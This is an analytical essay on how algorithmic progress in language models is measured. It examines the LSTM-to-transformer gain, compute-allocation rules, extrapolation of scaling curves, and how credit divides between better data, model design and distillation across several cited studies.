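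Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things. Fixing the transformer's budget shows how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match a model that a developer could have trained in 2023. Fixing the LSTM's budget shows how much compute a laboratory still using LSTMs at that scale would save by switching to transformers. The gain differs sixfold between the two, so anyone reporting a figure for a scale-dependent innovation needs to state both the budget and which algorithm it applies to.

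The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs is also a choice. It comes from a trend line through Epoch AI's database of notable models and is well below the largest runs of the period. If the Retro transformer had Gopher's budget of about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, the fitted curves would give about a 4,600-fold gain, more than three times the figure at 1.3 × 10²².

### Splitting the total

Adding the other innovations brings the total gain over an LSTM to 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues divide it into three factors:

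- 352 for moving from the LSTM to a Retro transformer with its compute divided according to Kaplan scaling.
- 3.7 for switching from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling.
- 2.6 for innovations that they treat as scale-invariant, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models.

On a log scale, the factor of 352 is the 72% of the total gain that they attribute to the transformer. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small innovations could account for some of the difference.

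Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 rather than measuring it in training runs. They assumed that the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct and used it to calculate the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's advice. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, such a model has about 50 billion parameters and trains on only 43 billion tokens. The best allocation reaches the same loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is 3.7 times less.

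This gain falls before it rises:

| Budget of the Kaplan-style run (FLOPs) | Gain from the best allocation |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

Kaplan's rule happens to be almost exactly right near 10¹⁹ FLOPs. It makes models too small at lower compute and too large at higher compute. An ablation near 10¹⁹ FLOPs would therefore have shown no penalty from using the rule.

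The calculation used the original constants of the scaling law. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs is about 2.4 instead of 3.7.

The two gains also assume different budgets. The 1,309-fold gain assumes that the optimally allocated transformer has 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, while the 3.7-fold gain assumes that the Kaplan-style transformer has that budget. In a chain of gains, each step has to start at the compute where the previous step ended. By the same published formula, a Kaplan-style transformer would need about 9.2 × 10²² FLOPs to match the optimally allocated one, so the gain from better allocation in a consistent chain is about 7.1-fold.

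Neither problem affects the total. The researchers obtained the architecture factor of 352 by dividing the total of 1,309 by the allocation factor of 3.7, so a larger allocation factor means a smaller architecture factor, and vice versa. An allocation factor of 7.1 would lower the architecture factor to about 185, and one of 2.4 would raise it to about 550.

Treating the later refinements as scale-invariant affects the total. The exponents of the Retro and modern transformers are close (0.089 and 0.093), and experiments this small can't easily show whether the difference is real or noise. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the gain from the refinements is constant, which is correct if the difference is noise. If it is real, the gain roughly doubles between 10¹⁵ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

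### How far the curves can be extended

In its discussion of the first version of the study, Epoch AI objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The experiments covered roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs, but the conclusions extended to 10²³. Epoch AI added that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale, so a slope measured on tiny models might not hold for large ones.

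The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. Fixing the transformer's budget at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs means estimating the loss of an LSTM trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, when the actual LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. That is an extrapolation of over eight orders of magnitude. Fixing the LSTM's budget at that value instead would reduce it to about five orders of magnitude.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the slopes by making the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. If the curves keep their fitted positions at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

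The unanchored range is too wide. Changing an exponent while keeping the coefficient fixed pivots the curve around a budget of one FLOP, so the curve also moves where the researchers have data. For example, changing the LSTM's exponent by a quarter of its gap with the modern transformer would move its reducible loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs from 3.4 to either 2.6 or 4.3. The training runs rule out errors that large. The anchored range is a better guide, but it still spans a factor of 74.

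The current version of the study states that the move to the transformer still accounts for most of the gain after a 25% change. This is the closest it comes to answering Epoch AI's objection. The claim holds at the low end of the anchored range, where the transformer's log share is about 64% if the other factors stay the same, but not at the low end of the unanchored range, where the share is about 20%. The test also assumes that each curve stays a power law, so it can't show what would happen if one of them bent.

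The study's own revision gives another indication of the uncertainty:

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| LSTM to modern transformer, at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| LSTM to transformer, at 2017 budgets | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to Kaplan-style transformer, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | 725 | 352 |
| Total, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | 6,930 | 3,360 |

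The gains at small scale rose, but the extrapolated total fell by half. With the curves anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, changing the LSTM's exponent by only 0.002 halves or doubles the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 still gives the older total of 6,930.

#### The LSTM that serves as the reference

The slope also applies to a particular kind of LSTM. The researchers used a plain design available in 2012, with settings based on advice from 2017, and left out later variants such as xLSTM. Every model had one layer, the depth that worked best at around 10 million parameters. Nobody would build a single-layer LSTM at 10²⁵ FLOPs, and a design that changed with scale might have a steeper curve.

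Other choices could bias the comparison in either direction. During training, the LSTM's gradients reached back only 32 tokens, which may have prevented it from learning longer connections. But all the models read just 128 tokens at a time, so the comparison captures little of attention's advantage on long texts.

The exponents for transformers vary between studies too. Gundlach and colleagues note that Tomer Porian and colleagues obtained values from 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokeniser and slightly different data. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.154 with a different tokeniser and dataset. The gap may remain if a change of data moves the LSTM's exponent by a similar amount, but the published experiments do not test this.

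#### Does architecture change the exponent at all?

Many researchers have expected the exponent to depend mainly on the data, and a better architecture to shift the curve sideways. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies whose results fit this view. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues found no difference in exponents between LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, or between two optimisers. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, found that the exponents for machine translation barely differed between standard transformers, a transformer-LSTM hybrid and a transformer with only a decoder, the part that produces text. They concluded that more data can make up for a slightly worse architecture.

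This evidence is weaker than it looks because neither study compared a pure LSTM with a pure transformer. Recurrent highway networks are only related to the LSTM, and the hybrid was still partly a transformer. Both studies also measured how loss falls with more data, whereas the disputed exponent describes how it falls with more compute.

An architecture can change the exponent for compute without changing the exponent for data. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponent for optimally allocated compute is αβ/(α + β), where α is the exponent for parameters and β the exponent for data. The corrected values are 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. If an inferior architecture had an α of 0.21 and the same β, its exponent for compute would be a quarter lower, about the proportional difference between the Retro transformer and the LSTM. A study that scaled only the data would find the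 same exponent for both architectures.

The most direct supporting evidence comes from speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers for *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, and Gundlach and colleagues report that the transformers had the steeper curve. Droppo and Elibol found that both architectures had the same irreducible loss, which they interpret as a property of the task and data.

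The extrapolation depends on the architectures sharing the same loss floor. Gundlach and colleagues let the floor vary in separate fits and got a value close to 1.9 for each architecture. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the Retro transformer's total loss would be about 2.7. If the LSTM's true floor were 2.8, no amount of compute would let it reach that loss, and the gain would be infinite. The small models in the experiments had losses far above either floor, so the fits provide only limited evidence about its true value.

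### Progress relative to what?

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, its measured gain can keep growing even if the algorithm stops changing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the 2025 scale, a comparison with LSTMs shows a further tenfold algorithmic gain over the seven years, or about 39% a year, although the algorithm is the same as in 2018.

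Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a sequence of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with the frontier budget of its year. The sequence improves by 63% a year measured against an LSTM, but by 0% a year measured against a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. The second rate is zero because they assume that the mixture-of-experts design always saves a factor of 2.

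The 63% comes almost entirely from the growth of compute. The study assumes that frontier budgets grow 4.2-fold a year. With the rounded exponents, the Retro transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to its compute raised to the power 0.33. Since 4.2^0.33 is about 1.6, the gain grows by about 60% a year even though the architecture stays the same.

With a Kaplan-style transformer as the reference algorithm, the rate increases with reference compute. At the same pace of compute growth, the gain from better allocation rises by about 4% a year as the reference run grows from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and by about 60% a year from 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs.

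A rate of algorithmic progress measured against a fixed old algorithm mixes the gains from new discoveries with the growing advantage of old ones as compute grows. It therefore doesn't show how fast current methods are improving. It also doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing, which forecasters often want to know.

Tillman (2026), in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought, makes that second comparison with figures from the study's first version. From 2017 to 2025, the gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the single switch from the LSTM to the transformer, so progress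 after that switch was much slower than either doubling time suggests.

A budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs can be fixed for either the LSTM or the transformer, and this choice changes the LSTM-to-transformer gain from 22-fold to 61-fold. It may partly explain why the first version of the study puts algorithmic progress at that scale at only 20-fold.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

The 0% figure holds only if the mixture-of-experts gain is constant. Tillman cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOPs and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both are inconsistent with a constant factor of 2.

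A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the study, raises another problem. The commenter reads a January 2025 paper as showing a 3-fold gain when a model uses one in eight of its experts and a 6-fold gain when it uses one in 32. To get the full gain, developers have to train these models on three and six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively, as a dense model. An experiment that uses the same ratio of tokens to active parameters for both designs would therefore underestimate the gain.

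If the gain were 2-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOPs and 7-fold at 10²², then with compute growing 4.2-fold a year, progress relative to a dense transformer would be about 17% a year instead of zero. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge in the current version that newer ways of scaling these models may be scale-dependent, but place those methods outside the period they studied.

### Choosing a performance threshold

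Studies that track the least compute needed for a fixed score face the same problem, since choosing a score also determines the scale of the comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time of the compute needed on ImageNet for five target accuracies:

| Accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The result is fairly stable up to an accuracy threshold of 80%, then changes abruptly near the limit of what older methods could do. The data term in the fitted equation limits 2012 methods trained on AlexNet's images to about 86% accuracy, however much compute the model gets, so at a threshold of 88% the compute-equivalent gain over those methods is infinite.

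Conversely, an easy threshold can hide the value of methods that work well only at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer the same compute as a 1989 image classifier, and the transformer performed poorly. They compare this to an algorithm with high fixed overhead, which is slower than a simpler one on small problems but faster on large ones. The fitted language-model curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOPs. If the curves hold below that point, replacing the LSTM with a transformer there would have counted as a step backwards.

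## Separating better data from better model design

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model in their scaling experiments on the same collection of web pages, so better data contributes nothing to their 3,360-fold gain. They considered adding a factor of up to 3 for data, taken from other researchers' results, but left it out because it was too uncertain. But training data has changed a great deal. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Developers now filter scrapes of the whole internet, pay experts to write examples, and train models on text that other models generated.

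### Why data is hard to isolate

Loss works well for comparing two architectures because both models predict the same text. It doesn't work for comparing two corpora (collections of training text) because some text is easier to predict. For example, a model trained on repeated boilerplate would reach a very low loss on that text but learn little from it.

The loss floor also varies with the text. Gundlach and colleagues cite Tomer Porian and colleagues, who obtained floors from 1.68 to 2.01 on two web corpora. Starting from 10²² FLOPs, lowering the loss by 0.3 takes roughly 200 times as much compute on the fitted curve for the modern transformer. A researcher who mistook a difference between floors for an improvement would therefore report a very large gain.

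Measuring every model's loss on one shared text avoids this problem, but it favours whichever corpus most resembles that text. Researchers usually compare corpora by training a model on each and giving the models the same tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the result depends on the choice of tests.

Statistical fits to past models don't isolate the effect of data either. Suppose one developer replaces the useless half of a corpus with useful text, and another invents an optimiser that lets a model learn twice as much from each token of the old corpus. Both changes have the same effect on the equation Ho and colleagues fitted, so the study's "data efficiency" covers both better data and better use of data.

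Comparing individual models is no easier, because developers differ in both their methods and their training data. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that Gopher, from 2021, matches two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replies that Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind, which developed Gopher, may also have had better methods, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

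### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) proposed a test that involves training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time. Millidge expected most of the gain to come from the data.

In September 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast published a larger version of this experiment, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe includes the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora range from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

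They measured each gain as follows:

1. Choose a recipe, a corpus and one of five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.
2. Train models of several sizes with that budget, and find the best size from the loss on unseen text from the same corpus.
3. Score the resulting model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.
4. Repeat at the other budgets to see how the score rises with compute.
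5. Find the least compute with which the newer recipe or corpus matches the older one's score, and divide the older one's compute by that amount.

Loss is a fair measure in the second step because that step compares only models trained on the same corpus. All the models also used the same tokeniser, the same batch size and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

| | Gain from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year |
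|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The separate gains are for a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The joint gain of 15 comes from compounding the published yearly rate over six years.

Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because efficiency gains multiply, this ratio exaggerates the difference. A 12-fold gain is about 3.6 doublings and a 3.7-fold gain is about 1.9 doublings, so data contributed about 1.9 times as much on a log scale. The ratio of multipliers also depends on the length of the period. If both gains continued at the same yearly rates for another six years, they would reach 144 and 13.7, a ratio of more than 10, but the ratio of their logarithms would still be 1.9.

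### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of the seven recipes and seven corpora at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, then fitted an equation that predicts each score by adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the corpus. The equation explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise.

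The compute gains suggest a much larger interaction. If the separate gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.88 a year. The joint gain is only a third of that. The joint yearly rate is between 1.49 and 1.65 (one standard deviation either way), and even 1.65 gives only a 20-fold gain over six years.

To work out the interaction, we need to know which corpus the researchers used when comparing recipes, and which recipe they used when comparing corpora. The written account doesn't specify this. The calculations here assume that the other contributor stayed at its 2019 version, so the 12.0 is for new data with the GPT-2 recipe and the 3.7 is for a new recipe on OpenWebText. In doublings of efficiency, the four combinations are then:

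| | OpenWebText (2019) | UltraFineWeb (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 recipe (2019) | 0 | 3.6 |
| OLMo-2 recipe (2025) | 1.9 | 3.9 |

The newer recipe adds 1.9 doublings on the old corpus but only 0.3 on the new one. The best additive fit to these four numbers still explains 94% of their variance, because the effect of data is so large. An R² of 88% is therefore weak evidence of independence. It means that an additive equation predicts most scores fairly well, but the joint gain depends on a single combination, the newest recipe with the newest corpus.

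Some of the shortfall may reflect scale rather than overlap. With UltraFineWeb, the GPT-2 recipe needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match its old result at 10¹⁹, so any further gain from the newer recipe starts from that smaller budget. If newer recipes help more in larger runs, their gain would be smaller at this budget even without any overlap with data.

#### From multipliers to shares

On the same assumption, the log shares of the joint gain are:

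| Rule | Model design | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Data first, then model design | 8% | 92% |
| Model design first, then data | 48% | 52% |
| Shapley value | 28% | 72% |

Data gets more than half the credit in either order, but its lead varies greatly. The Shapley value is the most stable of the three results. If the separate gains stay the same but the joint yearly rate is 1.49 instead of 1.57, model design's Shapley share is 25% and its share when it comes last is slightly below zero. If the joint rate is 1.65, those shares are 30% and 17%.

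If the researchers instead measured each contributor with the other at its 2025 version, the separate multipliers are the gains from adding each one last. Model design would then account for 48% of the gain if added last and 8% if added first. The Shapley shares would not change, but the 15-fold joint gain would mean that the two contributors reinforce each other instead of overlapping, because a new corpus alone would give only a 4-fold gain and a new recipe alone only 1.25-fold.

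Patel and Han may also have compared recipes on a corpus from between 2019 and 2025. They mention comparing the losses of two recipes on FineWeb-Edu, a later collection of educational web pages. If they used such a corpus, the separate multipliers would not determine either end of the range.

### What small models and easy tests leave out

Each of the 49 combinations had only one training run, although the curves used for the multipliers had at least three runs per point. The recipe for NeoX, an open model, did better than GPT-2's at smaller budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, possibly because of noise in the tests. Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty about recipes to be greater than their error bars indicate, because they could tune only a few settings.

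The choice of tests matters more. The Pile, a corpus whose 22 sources include medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. OLMES mostly asks general questions in ordinary English, and much of The Pile's specialised material may have been of little use for answering them. The ranking could be different on a programming test. The 12-fold gain therefore measures progress towards data that suits OLMES, though some of the corpora had other purposes.

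The small budgets also keep the experiment from showing the advantage of a bigger corpus. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. A run of 10²² FLOPs would need about 180 billion, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. The experiment therefore mainly measures text quality, and it probably understates how much newer corpora help large models, which also benefit from the extra text.

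Careful filtering may matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs the best text because its capacity is limited, whereas a large one can learn from mediocre text too. A strict filter can also leave so little text that developers have to repeat it dozens of times, which gives worse results than a larger corpus of lower average quality. This shortage is worse for frontier developers, who train some models on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends so that the models can be smaller and cheaper to run. The balance between quality and quantity at the frontier is therefore uncertain.

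Several improvements in model design also fall outside the experiment. The shared tokeniser excludes better tokenisers, and the fixed context length excludes most of the gains on long texts. Grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, doesn't count as a training gain. Some of OLMo-2's normalisation steps may help only in larger runs. Patel and Han cite such omissions to explain why their joint rate of 1.57 a year is well below the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

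#### Model design as a way to use more compute

Patel and Han argue that model research still mattered, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Changes in normalisation and initialisation addressed the instability, and FlashAttention and mixture-of-experts designs made large models more practical to train.

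This is an interaction between model design and compute. A grid that gives every combination the same small budget cannot include it, and neither can the 28% Shapley share. To credit it, an attribution would need compute as a third contributor and results from old recipes trained at large budgets.

Some evidence supports the argument. The GPT-3 recipe became unstable on The Pile even at these small budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues had trouble scaling transformers trained with an older optimiser. But neither result shows how much new recipes contribute to larger runs. Training the GPT-2 and OLMo-2 recipes on the same modern corpus at 10²¹ or 10²² FLOPs would be a better test. If the argument is right, the older recipe should fail more often or fall further behind as compute grows. Researchers would also need to record running time, because an old recipe could be efficient in FLOPs and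 still take too long.

### Comparing corpora in larger runs

DataComp-LM, a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, compared training sets at larger scales. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most older web corpora differed in compute efficiency by at most a factor of 3 at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs. Li and colleagues claimed a 10-fold gain for their new corpus.

The 10-fold gain suggests that filtering still helps above the scale of Patel and Han's experiment, since these runs used 10 to 1,000 times the largest budget in that experiment. The gain is also close to the 12-fold gain Patel and Han found, but the two studies used different tests and reference corpora, so the agreement may be partly luck.

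Gundlach and colleagues may allow data a factor of at most 3 because their study ends in 2023, before the new DataComp-LM corpus and UltraFineWeb appeared. If older corpora really were similar, much of the measurable progress in public web data came after the study period. Data's share would then depend strongly on the end date, and a constant rate of 1.51 a year would describe the progress poorly.

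The factor of 3 also doesn't fit easily into an attribution based on loss. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues multiply it by their measured 7.9-fold gain, by 2 for mixture-of-experts models and by about 1.6 for tokenisers, for a total of 75.8. Data accounts for about 25% of that total on a log scale. But the 7.9 comes from losses on one corpus, while the evidence on data comes from test scores. A filter that greatly improves test scores might barely change the loss on ordinary web text.

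The comparison of corpora does not show whether the gain from better data depends on model design. Researchers could test this by training models with a GPT-2-style recipe and a modern one on both an old corpus and the new DataComp-LM corpus, at 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOPs. Using two compute budgets would also show whether the gain from data changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Ben Sorscher and colleagues in which selecting the right examples changed the shape of the scaling curve, so a single multiplier may be as inadequate for data as it is for architecture.

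### Data aimed at the tests

Millidge makes a broader claim than the grid can test. He compares Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He writes that their architectures and training set-ups are nearly the same, but that Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to a larger corpus that matches the skills people test, including large amounts of machine-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

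Millidge likens this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Llama 2 might still know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but few people test for that. He also cites spending. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of scale, because Qwen3 also trained on more text. Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but doesn't show how much compute it saves them. Millidge acknowledges that he offers little detailed evidence and relies mainly on experience in the field.

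Epoch AI finds the argument plausible partly because model designs have changed so little. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The differences between their architectures seem too small to explain a gain that large. Better data could explain much of the rest, but so could innovations that save more compute at larger scales. The tenfold rate is also very uncertain.

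Patel and Han's results support Millidge's prediction for public web corpora and small models, but they don't cover the expert-written or synthetic data that he considers important. Testing the full claim would require recent training data from AI labs and two sets of tests, one of skills that developers deliberately trained and one of skills they ignored. If new data gives a large gain only on the first set, it has made models better at chosen tasks without making training more efficient in general. A new architecture that improves scores equally on both sets would then deserve a larger share of the credit on a broad measure of progress than on a popular benchmark.

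Byrnes makes a related distinction in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He expects better data to improve scores and practical usefulness more than it improves loss. As a check on his overall account, he considers nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost might consist of:

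| Source | Suggested factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Lower hardware costs | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |

The factors multiply to exactly 600 because Byrnes chose them to show that his account could fit. They aren't measurements, but the estimate for data would be easy to test by training nanochat on OpenWebText and seeing how much it costs to reach the same score. If the factor of 8 is right when the data is swapped first, the run should cost about $580.

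### When another model supplies the data

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", often using text the teacher generated. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold reduction in compute if we ignore the small loss in performance.

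Most of the saving disappears if the calculation includes the teacher. If training BERT took 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT took 3, the teacher and one student together took 103, so there was no saving over training BERT alone. If ten students share the teacher's training compute, each accounts for 13 units and the gain is 7.7-fold. With 100 students, it is 25-fold. These figures leave out the compute the teacher uses to produce its answers.

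Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, but studies of algorithmic progress usually count only the student's compute. If they attribute the student's improvement to better data, part of what they credit to data is due to the compute spent on the teacher. Epoch AI adds that distillation makes existing capabilities available with less compute but doesn't let a developer surpass the best available models at the largest compute budget. Distillation's compute-equivalent gain is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help at the frontier.

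Byrnes argues that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, the smaller models distilled from them improve too, and can replace models that cost more to run. Byrnes also thinks better data reduces the compute needed for training, but gives no general estimate of how much.

A commenter objects that distillation should produce a single jump in efficiency when developers adopt it. After that, small and large models would improve together, with the same gap between them. Byrnes replies that a student of fixed size keeps improving as its teachers improve, and the commenter largely accepts this. This means that growing compute for teachers can keep reducing the compute students need to reach a given level of performance, even if the distillation method stays the same.

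Researchers could test this by training students of one size with each year's best teacher, and other models of the same size on each year's best corpus of human-written text. If distillation is the main cause, the students should improve much faster. There is already some evidence that this explanation doesn't extend to all software progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data but still found very rapid gains in training efficiency.

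Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as data. The same commenter argues that synthetic data is algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it, and compares such data to the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn Go. Another notes that developers used an algorithm to filter FineWeb-Edu. Patel and Han count such filtering as a data improvement, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare the work of preparing a corpus with the work of designing a model. Someone comparing human-written text with computational methods would count it as an algorithmic improvement.

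For some methods, relabeling the categories doesn't separate the contribution of data from that of the algorithm. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Millidge calls it the main recent algorithmic advance but says it depends vitally on its datasets. If neither the tasks nor the training method improves the model without the other, the entire gain is an interaction, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

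## The transformer's share under different conventions

Published estimates of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain range from about 6-fold to more than 1,000-fold, so its share of algorithmic progress, measured in logs, ranges from about a fifth to almost nine tenths. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about how much better transformers are, and partly because they choose different scales, comparison systems and totals. These choices would change the share even if everyone accepted the same measurements.

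### A constant cut in loss

To estimate the transformer's gain from the historical record, Ho and colleagues added one constant, s, to the equation they had fitted to past models:

L = s × [(A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)]

The value of s is fitted between 0 and 1 for transformers and set to 1 for every other architecture. The data covered 103 transformers and 127 other models. Most of the others were recurrent networks such as LSTMs, but some were state-space models, a newer family that also carries forward a fixed-size memory.

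In the preprint, transformers had a 4.6% lower loss than other models of the same date, size and training data, with a 95% range of 3.0% to 7.0%. Ho and colleagues then calculated how much smaller a transformer's N and D could be while still matching the other models' loss. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the gain was 7.2-fold. On a log scale, that is 20% of the total algorithmic gain, which they rounded to 20,000-fold. In the NeurIPS version, they found a 5.4% lower loss, a 9.6-fold gain and a 23% share.

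The transformer's 9.6-fold gain has a 90% range of 4.3 to 34.5, which corresponds to shares of 15% to 36%. Those shares treat total progress as known, but it is also very uncertain. The NeurIPS version gives a 90% range of 3.3 to 11.3 months for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. If the transformer's gain is held at 9.6-fold, its share of nine years of progress ranges from 10% at the shortest doubling time to 34% at the longest.

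Even the apparent rise in the transformer's share from 20% to 23% depends on the total used. The totals implied by each version's preferred doubling time are about 7,400-fold for the preprint and more than 200,000-fold for the NeurIPS version. With these totals, the transformer's share falls from 22% to 18%.

#### Why the gain hardly changes with scale

In this equation, the loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a cut of a few percent is worth a lot of compute. With the best split between parameters and data, the loss is proportional to C^(−p), where p = αβ/(α + β). The preprint's estimates give a p of about 0.025. If a transformer matches an older architecture with g times less compute, then:

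s × (C/g)^(−p) = C^(−p), so g = (1/s)^(1/p)

With s = 0.954, g is about 6.5. The formula for g doesn't contain the budget C, so the gain is the same at every scale. But the published gains rise slightly between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPs, from 6.6 to 7.2 in the preprint and from 8.4 to 9.6 in the NeurIPS version. This is probably because the calculation did not use the best split at every budget.

The equation therefore assumes the near-constant gain, so it can't show whether transformers help more in larger runs. If they do, a single value of s can only average over the models in the dataset, nearly all of which were trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOPs.

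The curves Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their own training runs are quite different. If we add back their loss floor of 1.9, the Retro transformer's total loss is 10% below the LSTM's at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 16% below at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. With p = 0.025, a 16% cut would be equivalent to roughly 900 times the compute, not far from the 1,400-fold gain their curves imply at that scale. So the two studies disagree mainly about the size of the loss gap, and much less about how to convert it into compute.

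The gap may be smaller in the historical record for several reasons. The comparison group includes recurrent and state-space models from after 2017, which could use many of the same training improvements as transformers. The yearly trends in the equation may also absorb some of the transformer's effect, because all the transformers are recent. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, and they note that tests on passages of more than 1,000 tokens might show a larger advantage. The 16% gap, however, is an extrapolation from very small models.

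### Translation results and the "60-fold" gain

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared the transformer with two earlier systems for translating English into French. One was Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014 that took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train. The basic transformer matched its performance about 20% of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a 61-fold reduction in compute.

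The second was GNMT, Google's 2016 LSTM system, which already used attention to connect the two languages and took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train. A larger transformer matched it 68% of the way through a training run of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a gain of only 9-fold. Comparing the transformer with a one-year-old system instead of a three-year-old one thus removed almost half of the gain on a log scale. This is only a rough measure of how much recurrent systems had improved in between, because the two comparisons use different transformers and different levels of translation quality.

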